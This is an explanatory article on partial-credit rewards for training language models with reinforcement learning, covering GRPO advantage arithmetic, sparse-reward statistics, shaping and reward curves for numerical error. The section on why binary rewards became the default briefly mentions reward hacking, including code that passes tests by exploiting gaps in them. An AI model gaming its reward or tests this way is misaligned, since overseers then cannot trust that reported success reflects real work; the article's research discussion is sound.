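# Partial-credit rewards for training AI models on tasks with right and wrong answers

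## What partial credit for correctness means

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. A language model's scores can come from people's preferences or, on tasks with checkable answers (especially mathematics and programming), from a program that checks whether an answer is right. The simplest score from such a program is a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Partial credit is any reward above zero for an answer that is not fully correct, such as an estimate that is off by 2% or code that passes seven of its ten tests. Designers use it when the model succeeds so rarely that nearly all its attempts would score 0 under a binary reward.

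### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In a round of training, the policy samples a group of answers to a prompt, such as a physics problem. A verifier, a program that checks an answer against a reference value, a tolerance or a set of tests, examines each one, and the result determines the reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters slightly, making answers with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training the model R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 sampled answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

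"Better-paid" needs a yardstick. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each answer with the others in its group. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage of answer $i$ is

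$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and this number sets the direction and size of the update for that answer.

Take eight answers, one of them correct, under a binary reward. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The correct answer gets $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$. Each of the seven wrong ones gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$. (These figures divide by eight inside the standard deviation; software that divides by seven arrives at +2.47 and −0.35.)

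If four of the eight answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore has the side effect that a rare success moves the policy more than a common one, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update.

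### A cliff at the tolerance

Suppose the correct answer to a task is 100 and the verifier accepts answers within 1% of it. An answer of 101 earns a reward of 1, while 102 and 5,000 both earn 0, even though 102 may have come from sound working with one figure rounded too early and 5,000 from a confusion of units.

A graded reward pays them differently. One simple version is $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the relative error: the absolute difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the size of the true value. Its only merit here is easy arithmetic. For a group of four answers, the two schemes give:

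| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | +1.73 | 0.99 | +0.83 |
| 102 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.98 | +0.80 |
| 150 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.02 | −1.63 |

If we replace 101 with 200, no answer in the group is correct. The binary rewards are all 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The graded rewards still differ, giving advantages of +1.26 for 102, +0.36 for 150, −0.12 for 200 and −1.50 for 5,000. Partial credit is appealing because it ranks wrong answers, so the policy can learn from a group with no correct ones.

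### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers call a reward sparse when it is the same, usually zero, for nearly every answer the model currently produces. They call the opposite dense, but papers on language models use "dense" in two senses.

Here, a reward is dense if it grades whole answers finely. The function $1/(1+e)$ is dense because different wrong answers get different rewards, even though each answer is scored only once, with a single number, after it is finished.

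The other meaning concerns how often rewards arrive within one answer. *DeepSeekMath* describes two methods, outcome supervision and process supervision. In outcome supervision, an answer gets one reward at its end, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in it has the same advantage. In process supervision, a learned model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages.

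How often a scheme gives rewards and how finely it grades can vary independently. A scheme that marks each step simply right or wrong is dense in timing but coarse in its grades, while $1/(1+e)$ gives a single, finely graded reward. Step rewards help locate the error in an answer, and finer grading helps rank wrong answers. From here on, "dense" describes the grading of whole answers unless the text says otherwise.

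### The optimiser never differentiates the reward

Fitting a curve by gradient descent follows the slope of the error, which would move an answer of 102 towards 100. Policy training does not follow the slope of the reward function in this way, even when the function is smooth, and a short derivation shows why.

For a prompt $q$, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\, R(y)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$. The parameters appear in $\pi_\theta$ and nowhere else. Once an answer is on the page its reward is a fixed number, so differentiating $J$ means differentiating the probabilities and leaving $R(y)$ alone:

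$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) \right]$$

GRPO puts the advantage in place of the raw reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the update in a simplified form that makes the point plain:

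$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

The advantage only multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability, so the reward doesn't need a derivative and can come from a compiler or a proof checker. If the correct answer is 100 and the policy samples 102 and 150, the update reflects only that 102 scored higher than 150, not that 102 is two too high. The policy gets closer to 100 when it happens to sample a closer answer, or when strengthening the reasoning that led to 102 also makes better answers more likely.

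So a lookup table that returned the same four rewards as $1/(1+e)$ would produce exactly the same update. Smoothness matters only through how it ranks and spaces the answers that the policy actually samples. (Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no advantage at all, since the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.)

The spacing between rewards also matters a good deal, though. Scoring the earlier group with no correct answer (102, 150, 200 and 5,000) with a steeper function, $1/(1+100e)$, leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the advantages +1.73, −0.51, −0.58 and −0.65. The answer 150, which the gentler function encouraged, now loses probability. The update is close to what a binary reward would have produced if 102 had been the correct answer.

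Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. In a group of two answers, 5,000 and 5,100, the gentle function gives rewards of 0.0200 and 0.0196. Both answers are very wrong, but their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for one right answer and one wrong answer under a binary reward. A graded reward therefore gives the policy a training signal in such a group whether or not the difference between the answers is worth learning.

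### Where shaping came from

Rewarding approximations is much older than language models, and its usual name, shaping, comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines shaping as reinforcing successive approximations to a target response. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* traces the practice to 1943, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a wooden ball with its beak. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", which used the example of teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then moves to a higher line and stops rewarding the lower one.

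In the 1990s, researchers who trained robots by reinforcement learning borrowed the word "shaping" for extra rewards that speed up learning. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding each approximation as soon as the animal has mastered it, but a fixed formula such as $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the relative error, stays the same throughout training. If the correct answer is 100, it always gives a reward of 0.98 for the answer 102.

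### Why binary rewards became the default

GRPO was first used with graded rewards rather than binary ones. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model, a network trained to judge quality, and presented it as a strength of GRPO that an answer's probability could rise or fall by an amount that depended on its score. Later in 2024, *Tulu 3*, an openly documented recipe for training language models, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a scheme that gives a fixed reward, 10 in its runs, for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* used PPO and tested whether adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward would help. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the verifiable reward alone did better, and the added scores seemed mostly to introduce noise.

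*DeepSeek-R1* took the same approach a few months later. Its reasoning rewards came from rules rather than a learned model, because the researchers had observed that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, where the policy raises its score in ways that do not serve the designer's purpose. Retraining such models also takes a lot of computation. By 2026 the binary form was common enough that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it in its statement of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an equivalent answer and 0 otherwise.

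These are good reasons to distrust a learned judge, but they don't count against a fixed formula applied to the relative error, or against the share of tests passed. Such a formula needs no training, takes almost no compute and returns the same score every time. The *Tulu 3* comparison covers only one added score from one kind of learned model on one set of problems. Even under the R1 reward, a wrong answer could earn something, because a format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags was added to the accuracy reward with the same weight. Once every answer in a group has the tags, they all get the same bonus, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

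The binary reward's advantage over any graded formula is that it rewards only answers that pass the check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the remaining weakness solely to answers that pass verification without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in its tests. The drawback is that the binary reward gives no useful signal on problems so hard that none of the model's answers pass. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the book, verifiable rewards are often less noisy than human preferences, but positive signals may be rare, and the difficulty shifts from estimating a reward to finding any answer that earns one.

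### A signal and a second target

Credit for near misses provides a training signal where the binary reward gives none, but it also rewards the policy for something other than being right. In the table above, the binary reward makes the correct answer, 101, more likely and 102 less likely. Under the graded reward they get +0.83 and +0.80, so the update strengthens the wrong answer almost as much as the right one, even though a right answer was available to learn from.

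Partial credit can reverse which of two policies scores higher. On a task whose correct answer is 100, one policy always answers 102, and another answers 100 half the time and 5,000 the other half. The binary reward averages 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the relative error, the first averages 0.98 and the second about 0.51. Neither ranking is wrong in itself. An engineer who needs a rough estimate would prefer the first policy, while an examiner who marks only exact answers would prefer the second. Partial credit becomes a problem when the designer wants exact answers but chooses a reward that favors consistently close ones.

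DeepSeek's researchers saw a mild version of this with a graded reward unrelated to correctness. To stop R1 from mixing languages in its reasoning, they added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight drop in performance.

Whether the second target does harm depends on how well it aligns with the first, and an argument by Wen and colleagues helps define that alignment. They note that even a binary reward depends only on the final answer, so it rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. They prove that if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and the group is large and contains both correct and incorrect answers, sound reasoning gets a positive advantage on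 average and unsound reasoning a negative one. The same algebra gives this result for graded rewards if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are instead the average reward that each kind of reasoning earns.

For partial credit, the condition is that sound methods earn more of it, on average, than unsound ones. This seems likely to hold on a physics problem where a correct derivation with an arithmetic slip usually gives an answer within a few per cent of the true value. It can fail on a problem where every plausible answer lies between 90 and 110. A policy that skips the derivation and always answers 100 would then earn at least 0.9 under $1/(1+e)$, while a correct derivation with a slip that makes the answer ten times too large would earn only 0.1.

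## When a pass-or-fail reward is too sparse to learn from

Whether a task needs partial credit depends on how often a binary reward produces zero-advantage groups, in which every answer earns the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. A designer can estimate this frequency before training from the probability $p$ that the policy answers a prompt correctly and the group size $G$.

### The chance of a zero-advantage group

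The policy samples the answers in a group independently. All $G$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and all succeed with probability $p^G$. These outcomes exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{zero advantage}) = (1-p)^G + p^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
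| 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, but all-correct and all-wrong groups need different responses. At $p = 90\%$, nearly all zero-advantage groups are correct and the policy has little left to learn from them, whereas at $p = 10\%$ nearly all are wrong and come from the prompts the designer most wants the policy to learn.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that if the standard deviation divides by $G-1$, the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to $G-1$, whether one answer is correct or half of them are. By that measure, difficulty changes how often the policy gets a signal but not how large the signal is. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to set a working threshold, which is that at least 80% of groups should be mixed. For groups of eight, $p$ must then lie between about 0.18 and 0.82.

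Larger groups are less likely to have zero advantage, but they require more sampling. At $p = 1\%$, going from 8 answers per group to 64 cuts the share of zero-advantage groups from 92% to 53%, but raises the number of answers sampled per mixed group from about 104 to about 135. A lone success does get a bigger advantage in the larger group (+7.9 rather than +2.65). Finding one still takes about $1/p$ answers on average, regardless of group size, and if $p$ is zero, every group has zero advantage.

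### Why the average success rate misleads

The $p$ in the formula is the policy's success rate on a single prompt. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but every group has zero advantage. Sha and colleagues prove more generally that uncertainty about $p$ always makes the expected share of mixed groups lower than it would be if $p$ were fixed at its mean. If $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, 22% of groups of eight have zero advantage, compared with 0.8% when $p$ is exactly 50%.

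The gap can be far wider in practice. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite search queries, with a binary reward for retrieving a passage that contained the answer. Of the groups of eight rewrites, 18.34% earned zero on every rewrite. Yet in a check of the untrained model, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups. If the two figures describe comparable groups, about three quarters of all groups were correct on every rewrite.

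Rewrites from a prompted model found the answer among the first ten passages about 81% of the time. With $p = 0.8$, the formula predicts that 17% of groups have zero advantage, but the measured share was 93.5%. Success depended almost entirely on the prompt, so resampling rarely changed the outcome. Most of the zero-advantage groups probably had prompts that were too easy, though a designer who looked only at the 93.5% might have blamed hard prompts.

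### Direction before the first success

Partial credit can help with all-wrong groups because individual steps are correct more often than whole answers. Suppose a physics problem requires the right formula, which the policy uses in 2% of attempts, and correct arithmetic, which it produces in 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of a correct answer, $p$, is 0.1%, and only 0.8% of groups of eight contain one. But 15% of groups contain at least one attempt with the right formula, which partial credit can reward.

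Suppose that an arithmetic slip usually leaves the answer closer to the true value than the wrong formula does. A reward based on relative error then favours the right formula in most of those groups, even before any answer is correct. If training raises the formula's share from 2% to 90% and the arithmetic gets no better, $p$ rises to 4.5%, and 31% of groups contain a correct answer. The binary reward can now provide a learning signal, and the designer can start to phase out the partial credit.

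This bootstrapping works only under the condition given earlier, that sound methods earn more partial credit on average than unsound ones.

A graded reward can move a model closer to the right answer without the model ever reaching it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to produce a target string. The graded reward used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. One weakened starting model never produced an exact match under either the binary or the graded reward. But its average graded reward rose to about 0.6, so it was learning to write strings closer to the target.

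*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more successful case, on families of synthetic coding problems that pretrained models failed even with many attempts. After a long stretch of near-zero reward, accuracy climbed abruptly to nearly perfect. The researchers explored experience replay, a curriculum and verification during the attempt, as well as a warm-up with dense rewards, so partial credit is one of several plausible causes.

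### When shaping saves samples

The formula example suggests that partial credit helps by steering the policy away from hopeless attempts. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for small, fully enumerated environments such as mazes. They measure regret, the total reward a learner loses over $T$ rounds by not following the best policy from the start.

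The learner receives a shaping term $\widetilde V(s)$, a rough estimate of the reward still obtainable from state $s$. The estimate may be wrong, provided that the true value $V^*(s)$ never exceeds $\beta \widetilde V(s)$ for some factor $\beta \geq 1$. The learner can then use an action's immediate reward plus $\beta$ times the estimate for the next state as an upper bound on the action's value. If this bound is below $V^*(s)$ by a margin $\Delta$, the learner drops the action after on the order of $(\beta \widetilde V_{\max}/\Delta)^2$ tries. It also stops visiting states that can be reached only through such actions.

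In the resulting bound, the main term grows with $\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$, where $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the shaping could not rule out and $A$ is the set of actions. Without shaping, the whole state space takes the place of $S_{\text{remain}}$. Ruling out 99% of the states would therefore shrink that factor tenfold. (The full bound has a second term for the cost of discovering which actions to drop, but it grows only logarithmically with $T$.)

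Results from simulated mazes fit this account. Shaping greatly reduced exploration when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because half the maze was irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor where all exploration led the same way. Mildly distorted estimates did little harm, but badly distorted ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

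Language-model training has no table of states and usually no explicit exploration bonus, so the theorem applies only by analogy. Gupta and colleagues also use shaping to guide exploration and keep the original reward as the objective, whereas partial credit in GRPO becomes part of the objective. The useful lesson is that a partial-credit score saves samples if it separates promising failures from hopeless ones, and a smooth score that gives both much the same reward won't save many.

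### Binary and graded rewards on the same attempts

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) compared binary and graded rewards on the language model Qwen3-14B while holding almost everything else fixed. The model handled retail customers' requests from the benchmark $\tau^2$-bench by looking up and changing database records. The binary reward was 1 only if the task succeeded. The graded reward measured progress on the database fields that the task required the model to change.

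For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of attempts from the untrained policy, with six attempts at each of eight tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the policy for each reward, using the same batch and a single update. The score below is the average share of required changes to existing fields that the agent got right on 19 held-out tasks.

| Reward used for the update | Held-out score | Change from base |
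|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base) | 0.522 | |
| Binary | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Continuous | 0.563 | +0.041 |

The binary reward left the policy worse than its untrained base on four of five seeds, while the continuous reward improved it on four of five. The gap between the two rewards was 0.079 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.149). A three-level reward kept 96% of that gain, so most of the benefit came from having some credit between 0 and 1. A designer who can reliably tell partly right answers from hopeless ones may not need a finer scale.

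Rewards differed within about 65% of groups under the binary reward and 90% under the graded ones. That helps explain why graded rewards did better, but not why the binary update did harm. One update from 48 attempts may be noisy, though the noise would have to shift results in the same direction on four of the five seeds.

The held-out score also resembles the quantity that the graded reward measures, which biases the comparison in that reward's favour. Official task success is a fairer measure, and on it the graded reward beat the binary one by 5.2 percentage points. The experiment isolates the first update, so how the two rewards would compare after hundreds of updates is an open question.

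Graded rewards made no difference where the agent was too weak to produce enough partial successes to grade. Qwen3-4B, for example, completed the necessary chain of tool calls in only 24% of attempts, against about 70% for the 14B model. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, too, the attempts contained too little intermediate progress to distinguish graded rewards from pass-or-fail ones.

Giving more groups a signal doesn't guarantee a better policy. Bansal and colleagues replaced their binary reward with a graded retrieval score, which raised the share of groups with differing rewards from 6.5% to 41.4%. With the trained model's rewrites, the first three passages contained an answer 71.9% of the time, up from 68.0% with binary training, but searching with the user's original question did just as well. Adding a score from a rubric distilled from experts' judgments of rewrites lifted retrieval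 to 74.0%. The share of groups with differing rewards barely changed, rising to about 44%, but the differences the rubric added were more useful to learn from.

### Step rewards or more answers

Scoring individual reasoning steps also gives a denser signal, but many step rewards still require the model to reach a correct answer some of the time. A common method samples several continuations from the partial answer before and after a step, then rewards the step by the change in the fraction that end correctly. If no continuation succeeds, every step gets a reward of zero.

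Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a task it never solved, finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Two step-reward methods and a third method that encourages varied answers all left its success rate at zero. The researchers then estimated step values with stronger models that could solve the task. This gave about half the steps or more non-zero advantages, but the policy still failed and often degenerated into repeating characters. They didn't test a graded score for the finished path, such as the share of its nodes that were right, so their results don't show whether partial credit for whole answers would also fail.

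When the policy already succeeds fairly often, the problem with step rewards is the compute they require. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics and counted every token generated in training. To compute the step reward, they sampled four continuations at each of five points in an answer, and these continuations made up 91% of all the tokens. After equal numbers of updates, the step reward led plain GRPO with a binary reward by 1.5 points of accuracy. With equal tokens, plain GRPO completed 584 updates while the step reward completed 50, and the step reward finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind.

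Sampling one continuation per point instead of four narrowed the deficit at equal token counts to 6.8 points. Another method used less compute by predicting each step's value from the model's internal activations. It roughly tied with plain GRPO at equal token counts and fell slightly behind at equal training time. The tests covered small models, but on this evidence, a designer with a working binary reward would do better to use spare compute to sample more answers before adding step rewards.

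The placement of credit within an answer may matter less than the design of such methods implies. When Zhou and colleagues moved the credit onto the turns of the conversation where the database had visibly improved, the model scored 0.510, below the untrained base. Putting the credit on random turns worked about equally well, at 0.513, while spreading it over every turn gave the 0.563 in the table. The successful tasks needed five to eight tool calls, many of them lookups that left the database unchanged and so showed no visible progress.

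A formula based on relative error samples no continuations, so it avoids the extra tokens that sank the step reward.

### Changing the problems instead of the reward

A designer can also keep the binary reward and give the policy problems on which it sometimes succeeds. In the star-graph task, Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes. The policy learned to solve these and then the original graphs, with no change to the algorithm.

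Easier problems helped only if they exercised the right skill. On graphs with two branches, the policy learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Graphs with branches two nodes long could be solved with just a lookup. Training on either kind didn't help with the hard graphs. Training on a mixture of all four sizes did, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which difficulty will transfer.

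Dropping unsolvable prompts saves computation, but how much depends on the method. The DAPO algorithm first samples a group of answers to each prompt, then discards the group if all its rewards are equal. When Sha and colleagues ran it on 250 mathematics problems, it generated 8,256 answers to obtain the 3,840 it used. Using a smaller model's success rates to choose prompts cut the total by 10.6% at the same average accuracy. When Singh and colleagues compared methods at equal token counts, DAPO's discarding method scored 1.8 points lower than plain GRPO.

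Singh and colleagues did better by predicting the chance of success on each prompt before generating any answers, then training mostly on prompts where that chance was near 50%. This gained 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but there was no significant gain on the other four models tested on the same problems. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of their method.

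The share of mixed groups rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate, including those where accuracy didn't improve. A better predictor of accuracy gains was whether the policy failed more often than not on the candidate prompts, which held in five of six preregistered tests. So a high zero-advantage rate is a reason to investigate, but lowering it doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Prompt selection also gives the policy no direct practice on the skipped problems.

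Hints make a hard prompt solvable, so it can stay in training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the policy partway through a reference solution and adjusts how much of the solution it gets. Plain GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. Longer hints usually raised the success rate, though some lowered it, perhaps because the text differed from what the policy would have written. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains more generally that such help works because a group with both right and wrong answers becomes possible once the policy can reach a right answer at all.

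Hints and supervised warm starts both require worked solutions. A warm start trains the policy to imitate those solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Prakash and Buvanesh mention it as a possible remedy but deliberately leave it out of their experiments. If good solutions are available, a warm start is an obvious thing to try before designing a new reward.

Relabelling treats a failed attempt as a success at another goal, so it needs no worked solutions. The idea comes from a 2017 robotics method called Hindsight Experience Replay. In the star graph, a path that ends at node 9 instead of the requested node 7 is a correct answer to the prompt with node 9 as its goal. Relabelling suits tasks whose goals are easy to swap. It is much harder to apply to a physics problem, because someone would have to find a sensible question for which the model's answer is correct.

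### A decision rule

The designer first samples $N$ answers per prompt from the untrained policy to estimate each prompt's pass rate $p$. If all $N$ answers fail, $p$ is probably below $3/N$, or about 5% for 64 attempts, but it may not be zero.

Next comes the budget. Let $B$ be the number of answers that the training run can afford per prompt. If $p$ stayed at its starting value, the policy would produce about $pB$ correct answers to that prompt, and the number of mixed groups would be

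$$\frac{B}{G}\left[1 - (1-p)^G - p^G\right].$$

The choice then depends on where most prompts fall. The cut-offs of 1 and 10 below are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

- If $p$ is between about 0.2 and 0.8 at $G = 8$, keep the binary reward.
- If the zero-advantage groups are mostly all correct, find harder problems.
- If $p$ is low but $pB$ is above about 10, keep the binary reward and consider choosing prompts by predicted success.
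- If $pB$ is below about 1, score a sample of the failures with the proposed partial-credit function. Use it if the scores differ within groups and the better-scoring failures tend to use sounder methods. Otherwise, start with easier problems, hints or worked solutions.
- If $pB$ is between 1 and 10, run a short trial of both rewards on the same budget.

Suppose a run visits each prompt 20 times with groups of eight, so that $B = 160$. A prompt with $p = 10\%$ would yield 16 correct answers on average, and the binary reward should be enough. At $p = 1\%$ the average is 1.6, which calls for a trial. At $p = 0.1\%$ it is 0.16, and most such prompts would never be answered correctly during the run. A thousand similar prompts would still yield about 160 successes in total, and what the policy learns from one prompt may carry over to the rest, so the binary reward can work at a lower $p$ than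 the rule suggests if the problem set is large and uniform.

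## Turning a numerical error into a score

To give partial credit for numerical answers, a designer has to choose an error measure and a curve. The error measure determines how far an answer is from the true value, and the curve turns that distance into a reward, usually between 0 and 1. The examples so far used relative error and the curve $1/(1+e)$. A different error measure can reverse which of two wrong answers earns more, and a different curve can change the difference between their rewards.

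### Absolute error, relative error and log ratio

For a true value $y$ and an answer $\hat y$, the absolute error is $|\hat y - y|$, the relative error is $|\hat y - y|/|y|$, and the log ratio is $|\log_{10}(\hat y / y)|$, which is the number of factors of ten between $\hat y$ and $y$.

| True value | Answer | Absolute error | Relative error | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 10% | 0.04 |
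| 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 900% | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | −100 | 200 | 200% | undefined |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 9,900% | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | undefined | undefined |

Absolute error works for any true value, including zero, but it has units. It suits tasks where an error of a given size matters about equally whatever the true value is. *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (Fang, Zha and Di, 2025) trained language models to predict how long disruptions on New York's transit system would last, and measured the error in minutes. The disruptions lasted from 0 to 3,752 minutes, with a median of 13. A tolerance of 5 minutes is 38% of the median disruption but about 0.1% of the longest. A relative tolerance of 10% would have allowed an error of 1.3 minutes on the median disruption and more than six hours on the longest, and relative error is undefined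 for disruptions of zero minutes.

Relative error has no units, so one formula can grade lengths in millimetres and distances in kilometres. But it can be huge when the true value $y$ is near zero, and it is undefined at zero. *SpatialEvo* (2026), which trains a model on questions about three-dimensional scenes, avoids dividing by zero by using the larger of $y$ and $10^{-9}$ as the divisor. Even so, if the true value is 0, an answer of 0.001 has a relative error of 100,000,000%. A more useful minimum for the divisor is the size below which differences stop mattering. With a minimum of 0.1, the same answer has an error of 1%. For true values below 0.1, the measure changes, without a jump, to absolute error divided by 0.1.

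Relative error also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the true temperature is 1 °C, an answer of 2 °C is 100% off, but in kelvin the same error is less than 0.4%.

Relative error also differs between answers that are too low and too high by the same factor. A positive answer can never be more than 100% too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. For a true value of 100, the table shows a relative error of 90% for an answer of 10 and 900% for an answer of 1,000, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. The log ratio has the same magnitude for both.

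That symmetry makes the log ratio the natural choice for quantities that span orders of magnitude. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) introduced a dataset of Fermi problems, rough estimates of quantities that nobody can easily measure, and scored answers on this principle. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) writes the score out as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left|\log_{10}(\hat y / y)\right|\right).$$

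An answer loses a third of a point for each factor of ten it is off by, so it scores zero if it is off by a factor of a thousand. Both papers describe the score as giving full marks to any answer of the right order of magnitude, but the formula is stricter and gives 0.90 to an answer twice the true value.

The choice between relative error and log ratio hardly matters for small errors, because the natural logarithm of 1.01 is almost exactly 0.01. The two measures differ substantially once answers are wrong by a factor of two or more.

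Answers with the wrong sign need their own rule. When the true value is 100, answers of −100 and 300 have the same relative error. The log ratio is undefined for a wrong sign, so the designer has to choose a reward, normally zero. If the true value is negative and the code divides by $y$ instead of $|y|$, the computed error is never positive. Every answer then gets full marks, except that an exact answer fails if the tolerance is zero and the error must be strictly below it. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of questions about aerial images, avoids this problem by using its relative-error score only for positive true values.

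The score for a miscount can depend heavily on whether the error is measured in absolute or relative terms. *SpatialEvo* uses absolute error, giving 1 for an exact count, 0.3 for a miss of one and 0.1 for a miss of two. *RSLiveBench-UAV* uses relative error and averages the score over ten tolerances. If a scene contains 40 cars and the model answers 41, *SpatialEvo* gives 0.3 and *RSLiveBench-UAV* gives 1. If the scene contains 2 cars and the model answers 3, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1.

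### Five curves

Below, $e$ is the error the designer has chosen, and $s$ is a scale in the same units. The table uses relative error with $s = 10\%$, except for the ladder, which has its own fixed tolerances.

| Curve | Score | 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 900% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, clipped at zero | $\max(0,\,1-e/s)$ | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power law with $\alpha = 2$ | $\max(0,\,1-(e/s)^{\alpha})$ | 1 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
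| Exponential | $\exp(-e/s)$ | 1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.007 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+e/s)$ | 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| Ladder, 5% to 50% | share of ten tolerances met | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Fang and colleagues designed the power-law reward for transit delays. Raising its exponent $\alpha$ gives more credit to inexact answers inside the tolerance. An answer whose error is half the tolerance scores 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$, which makes the curve linear, and 0.94 with $\alpha = 4$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the score for every answer inside the tolerance approaches 1, and the reward becomes binary.

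The shape of the reward curve depends on whether the exponent sits inside or outside the bracket. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, trained a model to read values off charts that have no printed numbers, with the reward $(1 - e/0.02)^2$ for relative errors under 2%. This curve is steepest at zero error and flattens towards the 2% limit, although they describe it as gentle for small errors and harsher towards the limit. An answer that is 1% off scores 0.25. The power law with $\alpha = 2$, $1 - (e/0.02)^2$, would have given it 0.75 and matched their description.

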